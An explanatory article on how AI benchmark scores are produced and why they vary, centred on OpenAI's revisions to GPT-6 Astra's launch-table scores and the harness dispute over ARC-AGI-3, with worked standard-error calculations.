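# Changing an AI model's benchmark scores after launch: selective reporting by vendors and how to guard against it

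## What goes into a published benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI companies use benchmarks to measure how well a model, the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT, can answer exam questions, repair software or operate a computer. When a vendor (a company that makes or sells a model) announces a new model, it usually publishes a table comparing its scores with those of rival and earlier models. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that a top ranking can win customers and even help with hiring.

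Some of these scores later change. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, changed several scores for its model GPT-6 Astra within hours of announcing it. Whether such a change matters depends on how the company arrived at the score, which involves more decisions than a table can show.

The basic parts of a benchmark have fairly settled names. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at it, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. The grader may be code, a second AI model or a person. Code is fast and repeatable but can fail a valid answer that its author did not foresee. A model handles open-ended answers better but may not give the same answer the same score twice. Many current benchmarks test agents, which are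 models that use tools to work through a job in many steps. An agent needs a harness, the software around the model that sets its tools, its memory and the input it receives.

### From the model to the launch table

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 command-line jobs in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proof. Two days after Anthropic published the score, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the web page announcing that model, listed it beside Astra's own 57.9%.

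Anthropic first had to decide what to test. Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model's weights, and Anthropic used the final one. The checkpoint alone does not identify the product tested, because Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards to vetted users. Mythos scored 60.9%.

A published score also depends on reasoning effort, the setting for how much computation the model may use before it answers. Anthropic chose the maximum here, but more effort does not always help. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that penalises edits outside the task, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort because it made more small, unrequested changes at higher settings. Anthropic reported the medium score. OpenAI states under its table that each score is the highest the model achieved at any effort setting.

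Anthropic used a stripped-down mode of Claude Code, its own coding product, as the harness. The 37.3% score it quotes for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a run with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The comparison is therefore between pairs of model and harness.

Vendors also decide what to include in the prompt, the text that instructs the model. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message, similar to one in Codex, asking it to avoid unrelated cleanup and needless complexity, and disclosed this in a footnote. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced its model's out-of-scope edits, but reported the score obtained without that instruction.

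Anthropic ran each of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks 15 times and averaged the results. Vendors can change the number of trials from one model to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, reports that Anthropic used 5 trials on that benchmark for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6, and 5 again for Opus 4.7. The essay offers the innocent explanation that launch weeks are chaotic, some runs fail, and a team under pressure reports the trials it has.

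Terminal-Bench grades with automatic tests, so the grader causes few problems. When another model does the grading, the choice of judge can matter a lot. On DRACO, a benchmark of research questions, Anthropic had to replace the original judge model because it was no longer available. The DRACO paper had found that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of systems.

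A metric then combines all these results into one number. On Terminal-Bench, the metric is the average share of trials that succeed. Other metrics count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% under strict marking. The last step is rounding. Anthropic's card gives one score as 55.8% in the text and 56% in the summary table, and OpenAI rounds Astra's 97.6% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to 98% in its opening paragraph.

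Benchmark tables also include comparators, the rival or earlier models in the other columns. Vendors mostly copy these scores from the rival's own documents or from public leaderboards, although OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on one health benchmark. Copying can put scores from different measurements in the same row. OpenAI's 55.8% for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's in-house result, but its 44.5% for the older Claude Fable 5 matches the public leaderboard, where the model had five trials per task. Anthropic's in-house figure for Fable 5 is 42.0%. The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is therefore 11.3 points in OpenAI's table and 13.8 points in Anthropic's card.

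### Who decides, and what a reader can see

Benchmark makers set the tasks, the grader and usually the time limit, and the vendor decides nearly everything else. Forlini reports that separate research teams at OpenAI calculate the scores for different benchmarks and pass them to a central team for publication. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that the checkpoint, configuration, harness and grading set-up are all typically still changing in the final days before a launch.

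How much of this reaches the reader varies with the document. For Terminal-Bench 4.0 the difference looks like this:

| Choice | Who usually makes it | In Anthropic's system card | In OpenAI's launch post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Vendor | Final snapshot | Model name; research environment or public interface |
| Reasoning effort | Vendor | Maximum | Best score at any setting |
| Harness | Vendor, unless the benchmark prescribes one | Claude Code, stripped down | No note for this row |
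| Attempts per task | Vendor or leaderboard | 15 | No note for this row |
| Tasks | Benchmark's makers | 66, with a description | Benchmark name and version |
| Source of rival's score | Vendor | Public leaderboard, with harness and effort | No note for this row |

The contrast is partly due to the documents' different purposes. A launch post announces a product, and OpenAI's includes demonstrations, customer endorsements and prices alongside the scores, with the testing conditions in footnotes. A system card is a longer technical document on a model's testing and safety. Anthropic's runs to more than 200 pages, most of them about dangerous capabilities, misuse and the model's behaviour, with the coding and mathematics scores near the end. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is also mainly a safety document, and opens with a dated log of changes. It warns that the comparison values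 for OpenAI's earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the values at launch.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, lists short overviews of each model, with the date of the latest update, on its *Model cards* page and describes its testing method in a separate document. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation*, for instance, Google says it calculated its own SWE-Bench Pro scores using an internal harness and averaged them over five runs, while some other figures came from leaderboards.

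OpenAI's card is long, but the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that it has barely any detail on the company's internal hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can work out how much of a score may be luck.

### How much of a score is chance?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers might have written. A different draw would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, each simply right or wrong, then

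standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model scores 80% on 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points. On 1,000 tasks it is 1.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so the first result is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 91%, and the second with about 77.5% to 82.5%. Using 20 times as many tasks reduces the error only by a factor of about 4.5, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

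Comparisons are even less certain, since both scores carry an error. For two models tested separately, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Two models scoring near 80% would have to differ by about 3.5 points on 1,000 tasks, or about 16 points on 50, for chance to be an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. Miller recommends a more precise test that compares the models question by question, which removes some of the chance variation due to the choice of questions. This test requires each model's result on every question, which launch tables do not include.

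Chance also affects scores because the same model can score differently when it is run on the same test again. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three openly available models with two harnesses on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each configuration. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, although nothing was changed between runs. Qwen3-32B's score ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% in one harness.

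Much of this spread arises because models choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should in theory always make the same choice. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied at zero, with Qwen3-32B ranging from 19.8% to 25.2%. Small differences in how servers round numbers and group requests can change a word early in a task, and the agent may then follow a different strategy. The three models they tested were much weaker than those in a 2026 launch table, so the exact spread may be different for newer models.

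Repeating each task reduces the variance of a benchmark score (the square of its standard error), but only partly. Miller splits this variance into a part from the choice of tasks and a part from the randomness of the answers, and extra attempts reduce only the part from the answers. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a second attempt at each task cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

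Anthropic puts the standard error of its Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores at 1.6 to 2 points. Publishing an error figure is good practice, and most launch tables omit one. But for a score of 55.8%, the formula gives 6.1 points for a single attempt at each of the 66 tasks, and 1.6 only if all 990 trials count as separate tasks. Miller warns against counting trials this way, because 15 attempts at one task are not 15 independent pieces of evidence. Anthropic's figure seems to describe how much the score would change if the company reran the same 66 tasks, and it probably understates the uncertainty about performance on command-line work in general. For Terminal-Bench-Science, a related benchmark of 70 tasks, Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points and attributes most of it to the tasks. Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is barely larger than one standard error,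 even using Anthropic's estimate of 1.6 to 2 points.

### Which choices move scores most

Chance explains only some of the disagreement between testers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that benchmarks many companies' models, examined the other steps in producing a score in *Why benchmarking is hard*, which the news site The Decoder covered in January 2026. Epoch AI found that the choice of harness affects scores more than any other choice in setting up an agent benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15.

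The company serving the model was the largest source of variation overall. This mostly concerns open models, which many firms host on their own machines. Epoch AI put the same questions to the same models through different hosts and found that some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests when busy. It counted those errors as wrong answers, which exaggerates the gaps compared with a careful published test. Scores can also differ between interfaces to a single host. The Chinese vendor MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A vendor testing its own closed model avoids most of these faults, so the result on harnesses is more relevant to launch tables.

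Epoch AI found that changing settings such as the prompt and temperature made no statistically significant difference to one model's scores on GPQA Diamond. The scores varied between 74% and 80%, a range The Decoder reported in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. GPQA Diamond has only 198 multiple-choice questions, so the formula above gives a standard error of about 3 points for one pass through it. Repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Epoch AI also found that vendors' published scores on GPQA Diamond matched independent runs.

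Epoch AI judged that the computer an agent works on has a moderate effect on scores, but this effect can exceed the gap between leading models. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, Anthropic found that its choice of computing infrastructure shifted scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by several points. Terminal-Bench's developers have since used the same line of research to set memory and processing power for version 4.0. They also now allow eight hours for every task, so that leading models rarely run out of time.

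### What can change after launch

A vendor can change a published score without changing how it runs the test. It may have mistyped a figure, copied a rival's score from an outdated leaderboard, or run the test again. Astra's coding score rose this way on launch day, from 57.7% to 57.9%, a change so small that a rerun alone could produce it.

A vendor can also change how it measures, for example by using another harness, a longer time limit or a different grader, or by correcting a setting. The tasks keep their name, but the new score measures something slightly different. OpenAI revised Astra's results on the health benchmark HealthBench in its system card on 22 September 2026, citing a misconfiguration in the earlier tests.

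The makers of a benchmark can also change the benchmark itself. Between versions 3.0 and 4.0, Terminal-Bench dropped 8 tasks and repaired 19. Some had become too easy to distinguish between models, and others had solutions circulating publicly. Its makers now number versions so that testers know what to do with old results. A change in the first digit means testers must run the models again, a change in the second means they can regrade existing runs, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid. By that rule, one model's score on version 3.0 isn't comparable with another's on 4.0, even if neither vendor has changed its model or method.

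## What did OpenAI change after it announced GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra twice on 3 September 2026, with different scores in the second version. Within two days it had changed most of them back. An internet archive saved copies of the page during the afternoon, and Forlini compared them for *Fortune*.

### The first two days

OpenAI planned to publish the post at 2 p.m. Eastern time and did so shortly afterwards. The archive saved five copies between 2:23 and 3:11, all of which gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%. OpenAI withdrew the page during this period. At 3:32 it announced the launch on X, but the link returned an error. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted the link again at 3:50, mentioning "a little snag", but readers still got the error. The page was loading about an hour later. The sixth archived copy, from 5:20, had new values in five rows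 of the score table.

When Forlini asked about the withdrawal, OpenAI first blamed a bug in its content management system, then an internet outage. Finally, it said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the benchmark scores had nothing to do with it.

Some of the scores had changed again by the evening of 4 September, when Forlini's article appeared. A copy of OpenAI's English page from 5 September has another set of scores. The table below gives the successive values. A dash means that Forlini gives no separate figure for that day.

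| Benchmark and model | 3 Sept, first version | 3 Sept, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept | 5 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better), Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better), GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
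| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | – | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | – | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | – | 56.4% |

By 5 September OpenAI had restored five of the eight figures to their first published values. It kept the changes to Astra's Terminal-Bench score and to the two Anthropic scores on HealthBench Professional. People who opened the page on launch evening, when the link first worked reliably, saw five numbers that OpenAI withdrew within two days.

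The changes of 3 September came between a version that few people saw and the one that OpenAI promoted, so they could be seen as late edits. Before publication, OpenAI had also slightly raised Astra's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 from the figure in the embargoed draft it sent to journalists. The reversals of 4 and 5 September were clearly post-launch revisions.

### Hallucinations

The hallucination benchmark is internal to OpenAI. Its row in the table probably refers to the launch post's "capability-hallucination evaluation", which counts a model's misleading claims about its own capabilities.

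Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the first version and 4.7 times Astra's in the evening version. The ratio rose because Astra's rate roughly halved, while Sol's fell by a smaller proportion. The absolute gap shrank from 8.0 to 7.4 points, since Sol's rate fell by 2.8 points and Astra's by 2.2. On 5 September, OpenAI's post described Astra as "three times less likely" than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities in one evaluation. If that sentence refers to this benchmark, it matches the original rates rather than the evening ones.

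OpenAI has not published the number of test items, so we can't tell whether chance could explain the drop. If we treat the two results as separate runs, a fall from 4.2% to 2.0% would be statistically significant at the 95% level on a test of about 475 items or more. Sol's fall from 12.2% to 9.4% would require about 940 items.

Both models' rates fell together and then returned to exactly their first values. Fresh runs would rarely produce the same decimals for both models, so OpenAI probably restored the old numbers instead of measuring again. A different setting or grading method would explain the joint fall better than luck would, but OpenAI has not said what it changed.

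### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 43 problems in the current Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and two of them are public. The scores in the launch table are consistent with a test on the other 41. Solving 36 of those gives 87.8%, 33 gives 80.5%, and 32 gives 78.0%. Astra's 97.6%, which OpenAI never changed, matches 40 of 41. Sol's 83.0% is slightly off, because 34 of 41 is 82.9%. Somebody may have rounded that to 83% and later written it as 83.0%.

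So each problem is worth about 2.4 points. Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% equals four problems. OpenAI restored credit for two of them on 4 September and for the other two by 5 September. Sol's score fell by one problem and then recovered.

These few problems doubled Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 from four problems to eight, or from 9.8 points to 19.6. By the rough formula for comparing separate tests, the original lead is 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance, and the evening lead is 2.8, well past it. The revisions also changed how Anthropic's latest model, Fable 5.1, ranked against OpenAI's older model, Sol, in mathematics. Fable 5.1 was ahead in the first version, behind in the evening version, which stayed up for at least a few hours, level on 4 September and ahead again on 5 September.

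A rerun alone could explain why Fable 5.1 solved four fewer problems, but this isn't especially likely. The standard error of a score of 87.8% on 41 problems is 5.1 points, so the drop is about two standard errors. But part of that error comes from the choice of problems, and a rerun uses the same ones. The variation between runs depends on how many problems the model solves only some of the time. If it always solved 30 of them, never solved three, and had an even chance on each of the remaining eight, two runs would differ by four or more problems about 8% of the time.

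The evening figure may also have come from another source or set-up. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath itself. *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, published by The Decoder, reports that Epoch's result for the older Claude Fable 5 was 88%, using its standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. That agrees with the 87.8% OpenAI listed for Fable 5 on 5 September. OpenAI does not say where it got any of its three values for Fable 5.1.

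### The other three benchmarks

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI built its own version from 20 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It used vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026 so that they were less likely to be in models' training data. Astra scored 39.0% on this version. Raising Sol's score from 5.5% to 11.5% cut Astra's result from 7.1 times Sol's to 3.4 times, and restoring the lower score reversed this. The change is small in absolute terms, since it means Sol exploited an average of 2.3 of the 20 vulnerabilities instead of 1.1.

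OpenAI has given two explanations of this change that are hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that it was considering a return to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy for Sol, which implies that 11.5% overstates what a customer would get. But in a footnote on the page it had online on 5 September, OpenAI calls the restored 5.5% an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. It adds that customers who run Sol at maximum effort would not face that limit, and that at similar settings the model reached 11.5% "when hitting fewer limits", which implies that 5.5% is too low. The explanations could both be true, for different settings, but OpenAI put the lower number in the table and the higher one in a footnote, which makes Astra's improvement look larger. The footnote does at least give readers both values, which the launch post does for none of the other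 seven figures.

The change hardly matters on Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenAI raised Astra's score by 0.2 points, which increased its lead over Fable 5.1 from 1.9 points to 2.1. If OpenAI made 15 attempts at each of the 66 tasks, as Anthropic did, the extra 0.2 points represent two more successes in 990 attempts.

The changes to HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians, favoured Anthropic. Astra scored 63.4%. Its lead over Fable 5.1 fell from 6.8 points to 5.3, and its lead over Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, fell from 8.9 to 7.0. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself for this test and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Anthropic's safeguards caused Fable 5.1 to refuse a question, OpenAI used Opus 5's answer instead, so the rise in Opus 5's score may account for some of the rise in Fable 5.1's. OpenAI made the corrections even though presumably no one would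 have noticed if it had left both scores alone.

### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the scaffold (or harness) and the run. The spokesperson said the company "made fixes" for the launch post so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". A spokesperson said of the change from the embargoed draft that OpenAI always verifies its scores before publication and that adjustments at that stage are normal.

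Noise could easily explain the Terminal-Bench change, and it could explain the HealthBench ones. It is a weaker explanation for a ten-point drop on FrontierMath or a halved hallucination rate. The reversals also cast doubt on the claim about fixes, because if the evening figures were corrections, OpenAI replaced five of them with uncorrected figures over the next two days. More likely, at least some of the evening figures were mistakes or came from a set-up that OpenAI later decided was unsuitable. The company has explained only the ExploitBench figure in enough detail to check.

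Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who was not surprised by the updates, told Forlini that last-minute changes usually come down to launch logistics, though vendors should say what has changed. That explanation is plausible for the afternoon of 3 September. With dozens of rows, separate teams supplying the numbers and a page being published and taken down, somebody could easily have pasted in figures from the wrong run. But logistics don't explain why sound figures would need changing twice.

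The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. Forlini had raised the possibility of benchmaxxing, an informal term for raising benchmark scores without a matching gain in general ability, in this case by rerunning tests under different conditions. Reuel and Hardy replied that a vendor can do this "in a very tight timeframe" and that it helps with marketing, but they offered no evidence that OpenAI had done it with Astra.

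The 0.2-point increase on Terminal-Bench is not a convincing example of a gain from reruns, though Forlini suggests they could explain it. Anthropic estimates the test's standard error at 1.6 to 2 points, so a company that kept rerunning it to get a better score could usually expect to gain more than 0.2 points.

Reuel and Hardy's complaint that the system card barely documents the internal hallucination benchmark is stronger. The hallucination chapter in the published card has only one subsection, which covers conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged factual errors. That seems to be a different test from the one in the launch table. The card also reports that Sol's rate was four times Astra's on a test of misleading statements in coding tasks and ten times Astra's on a test with a broken search tool, but neither matches the table's ratio of about three. Readers who want to know why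 the rate halved and then doubled again cannot tell which test produced it, so they cannot repeat the test.

### Evidence about motive

Of the eight figures that OpenAI changed on 3 September, four moved in Astra's favour and four moved against it. The four in its favour were Astra's own hallucination and Terminal-Bench results and the lower FrontierMath scores for Fable 5.1 and Sol. Counted by benchmark, the changes favoured Astra on two and went against it on two, while the hallucination result depends on whether one compares the ratio or the gap. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, acknowledged that some changes went against Astra but judged that the pattern "runs mostly one way", which these counts do not support.

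TNW's case is stronger if the size and prominence of the changes count. The largest change in points was a drop in the FrontierMath score of Fable 5.1, the model from OpenAI's main competitor, and OpenAI features that benchmark in its opening paragraph. A halved hallucination rate is also an attractive result to advertise at a product launch.

The reversals are evidence against a deliberate plan, since a company that had lowered a rival's score on purpose would have little reason to restore it so soon. But OpenAI was answering a reporter's questions about the page at the time, which may have prompted some of the reversals. OpenAI's changing account of the withdrawn page is also some reason for suspicion, though a company can be evasive about an outage without having tampered with its scores.

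The archived pages give little evidence of OpenAI's motive. They show which numbers it published and roughly when, but not when it ran each test, how many runs it had to choose from, or who decided to replace a figure. A hurried team that pasted in the wrong results could have made the same changes as a team that went looking for better ones. I think haste is more likely, mainly because the changes went in both directions and most of them did not last.

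### Later versions and corrections

The table also differed between languages. On 10 September, OpenAI's Spanish and Japanese pages listed Claude Fable 5 at 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, one problem more than the 87.8% on the English page of 5 September. The Dutch page of 10 September listed 87.8%. It also had a row for the easier FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, which that English page lacks. The same part of the Dutch table compares against Gemini 3.7 Flash where the English one uses Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it may come from an earlier draft.

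OpenAI keeps a dated change log for the system card but not for the launch post. The log has entries for 9, 22 and 29 September. One records the removal of a chart, but none mentions the changes to the launch table. Apart from the ExploitBench footnote, nothing on OpenAI's own pages shows that those scores were ever different.

The 22 September entry covers the HealthBench misconfiguration. Astra's corrected score on HealthBench Professional is 64.7%, up from 63.4% in the launch post, and its lead over Sol is 4.2 points, up from 2.9. The entry gives a date and a general reason for the change, which the launch post does not, but it omits the old values and does not describe the misconfiguration.

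## Can two different scores for the same model both be right?

Astra has two correct scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. OpenAI's launch post reports 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on launch day by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that makes the benchmark, confirms that score but also reports 62.7% for the same model on the same set of games. The two scores come from different harnesses, which differ mainly in how much the model can remember from one move to the next.

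### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. ARC Prize has published 25 of them, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and reserves the other 55 for a competition. Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by pressing keys or clicking on cells. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

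The metric rewards solving a game in few actions. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the model took, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median among the people who completed that level:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)².

Because the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions is squared, a model that needs 41% more actions than the baseline gets half the credit, and one that needs twice as many gets a quarter. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The model then scores zero for that level and for all later ones, which count for more in the game's average. A model that keeps forgetting what it has worked out therefore loses marks quickly, because it wastes actions and then runs out of them.

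### What the original harness discarded

In its paper, ARC Prize said it would use no harness for official scores, meaning no software that helps with the games. But some software has to show the model each grid and carry out its chosen action, and that software also controls what the model sees of its own history. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By then, ARC Prize was calling the software that connects the model to the games its standard harness.

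On each turn, the model received the current grid and a history of earlier grids and its own replies. It reasoned privately, then wrote a reply that ended with an action. The harness carried out the action and added the reply to the history. The model's instructions said, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The reasoning was not part of the reply, so the harness discarded it. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every action.

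The harness also limited the history to 175,000 characters and dropped the oldest messages once it passed that limit, a method known as rolling truncation. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 42 grids at most. People need around 50 actions for the sixth level of one game, so even a model that played as efficiently as a person would lose the level's first moves from its history before finishing it.

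OpenAI changed both of these things with two settings in its current API, the interface through which other software calls its models. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from each turn in the conversation, so the model can continue a plan instead of reconstructing it. Compaction replaces a history that has grown too long with a summary, so a rule the model discovered early can remain available after the original messages are gone. Neither setting adds information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex.

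### OpenAI's experiment in July

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI published a test of Sol on the public games. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings, where it wrote about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. In one game, Sol completed all six levels with those settings, while no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

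This is good evidence that the official harness lowered Sol's score. It doesn't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI reports a score only for the two together. The experiment also complicates ARC Prize's earlier explanation for models' poor results. After studying 160 replays in May, ARC Prize concluded that models could beat a level without learning the game. The harness deleted the model's reasoning after each move, which may have caused some of that failure to learn.

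News coverage soon used the new figure in an invalid comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set Sol's 38.3% against the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored in official testing. The article explained that OpenAI had used its own set-up, but the two models had also played different games, Sol on the public set and Opus 5 on the semi-private one. Sources disagree about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public ones as harder. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, fit the paper's description better.

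François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but said general settings available to every API customer were fair. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had disadvantaged OpenAI. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if vendors use different settings, but considered it acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

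His distinction follows from an experiment in the original paper. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a custom harness and 97.1% with one. In another, it scored 0% with or without one. ARC Prize concluded that a score obtained with a custom harness mostly measures the ingenuity of the people who wrote the harness. That objection is much weaker against a general memory feature, which OpenAI did not design for these games.

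### ARC Prize's two sets of scores for Astra

When ARC Prize tested Astra in September, it ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort with each of two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the vendor's own memory features, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. These are the results on the semi-private games:

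| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

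Changing the harness made a bigger difference than changing the reasoning effort. As TNW pointed out, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. When Astra solved a game with both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and finished about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter.

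With the Standard harness, a model's score depends partly on how well it takes notes. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact, algebra-like shorthand for recording positions, rules and unfinished plans, and that its notes were more precise than those of other models. Note-taking might also explain why the table shows Astra doing twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. A model that does no private reasoning has to do all its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize has not confirmed this explanation, and each score comes from a single run, so chance may account for part of the gap.

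It is also unwise to read much into differences among scores from 98.0% to 99.9%, because each comes from a single run. OpenAI's own figure changed within that range. TNW reports that the embargoed draft of the launch post gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, whereas the published figure was 99.9%. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, and the published one matches the high-effort run. OpenAI probably replaced one run with the other, but this is an inference from the matching decimals, since the company has not explained the change. Such a replacement would fit OpenAI's practice of reporting the best score at any effort setting, which tends to flatter a model slightly.

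The swap left a small mismatch in the launch post, which quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, saying that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calculated that percentage from the maximum-effort run, which scored 98.6%, not from the run behind the headline score. The maximum-effort run also used the Provider Adapter, so the claim that Astra reached human parity applies to the model with its memory features turned on.

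### Did the Standard harness change between July and September?

Comparing Astra's 62.7% with Sol's earlier 7.8% makes sense only if ARC Prize tested both models in the same way. It probably did, since three descriptions of the testing fit the same design. Under the April instructions, the model's visible reply carried forward. OpenAI's July article describes a harness that kept brief notes but no private reasoning, and ARC Prize's September article describes one that keeps the notes a model chooses to write.

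ARC Prize's changelog, as of November, lists new versions of 15 games and two changes to the metric, but no change to the harness. One metric change made the median human the baseline instead of the second-best human, and the other raised the limit on efficiency from 1.0 to 1.15 times the baseline. Both changes were already in the 20 April paper, so they can't explain the gap between Sol and Astra.

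This evidence doesn't rule out a small change in testing. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the testing code has its own repository, so a change there might not appear in the changelog. The Decoder also reported a dispute in July over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features already in Claude's API. If ARC Prize used a newer type for Astra, the two scores would be slightly less comparable. But such a small difference is unlikely to explain most of a 55-point gap.

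### The comparison that spread

OpenAI's launch table lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5 in the same row. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it ran Astra with its own API harness and changed two settings "to better match real-world performance", but does not mention there that the other two scores came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it repeated the 99.9% and 7.8% in its launch coverage without a caveat.

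The table below shows how much the comparisons change when the conditions match. When Opus 5 beat Sol's score, The Decoder reported that Sol had been tested at maximum effort. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort because it had little time before the release, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

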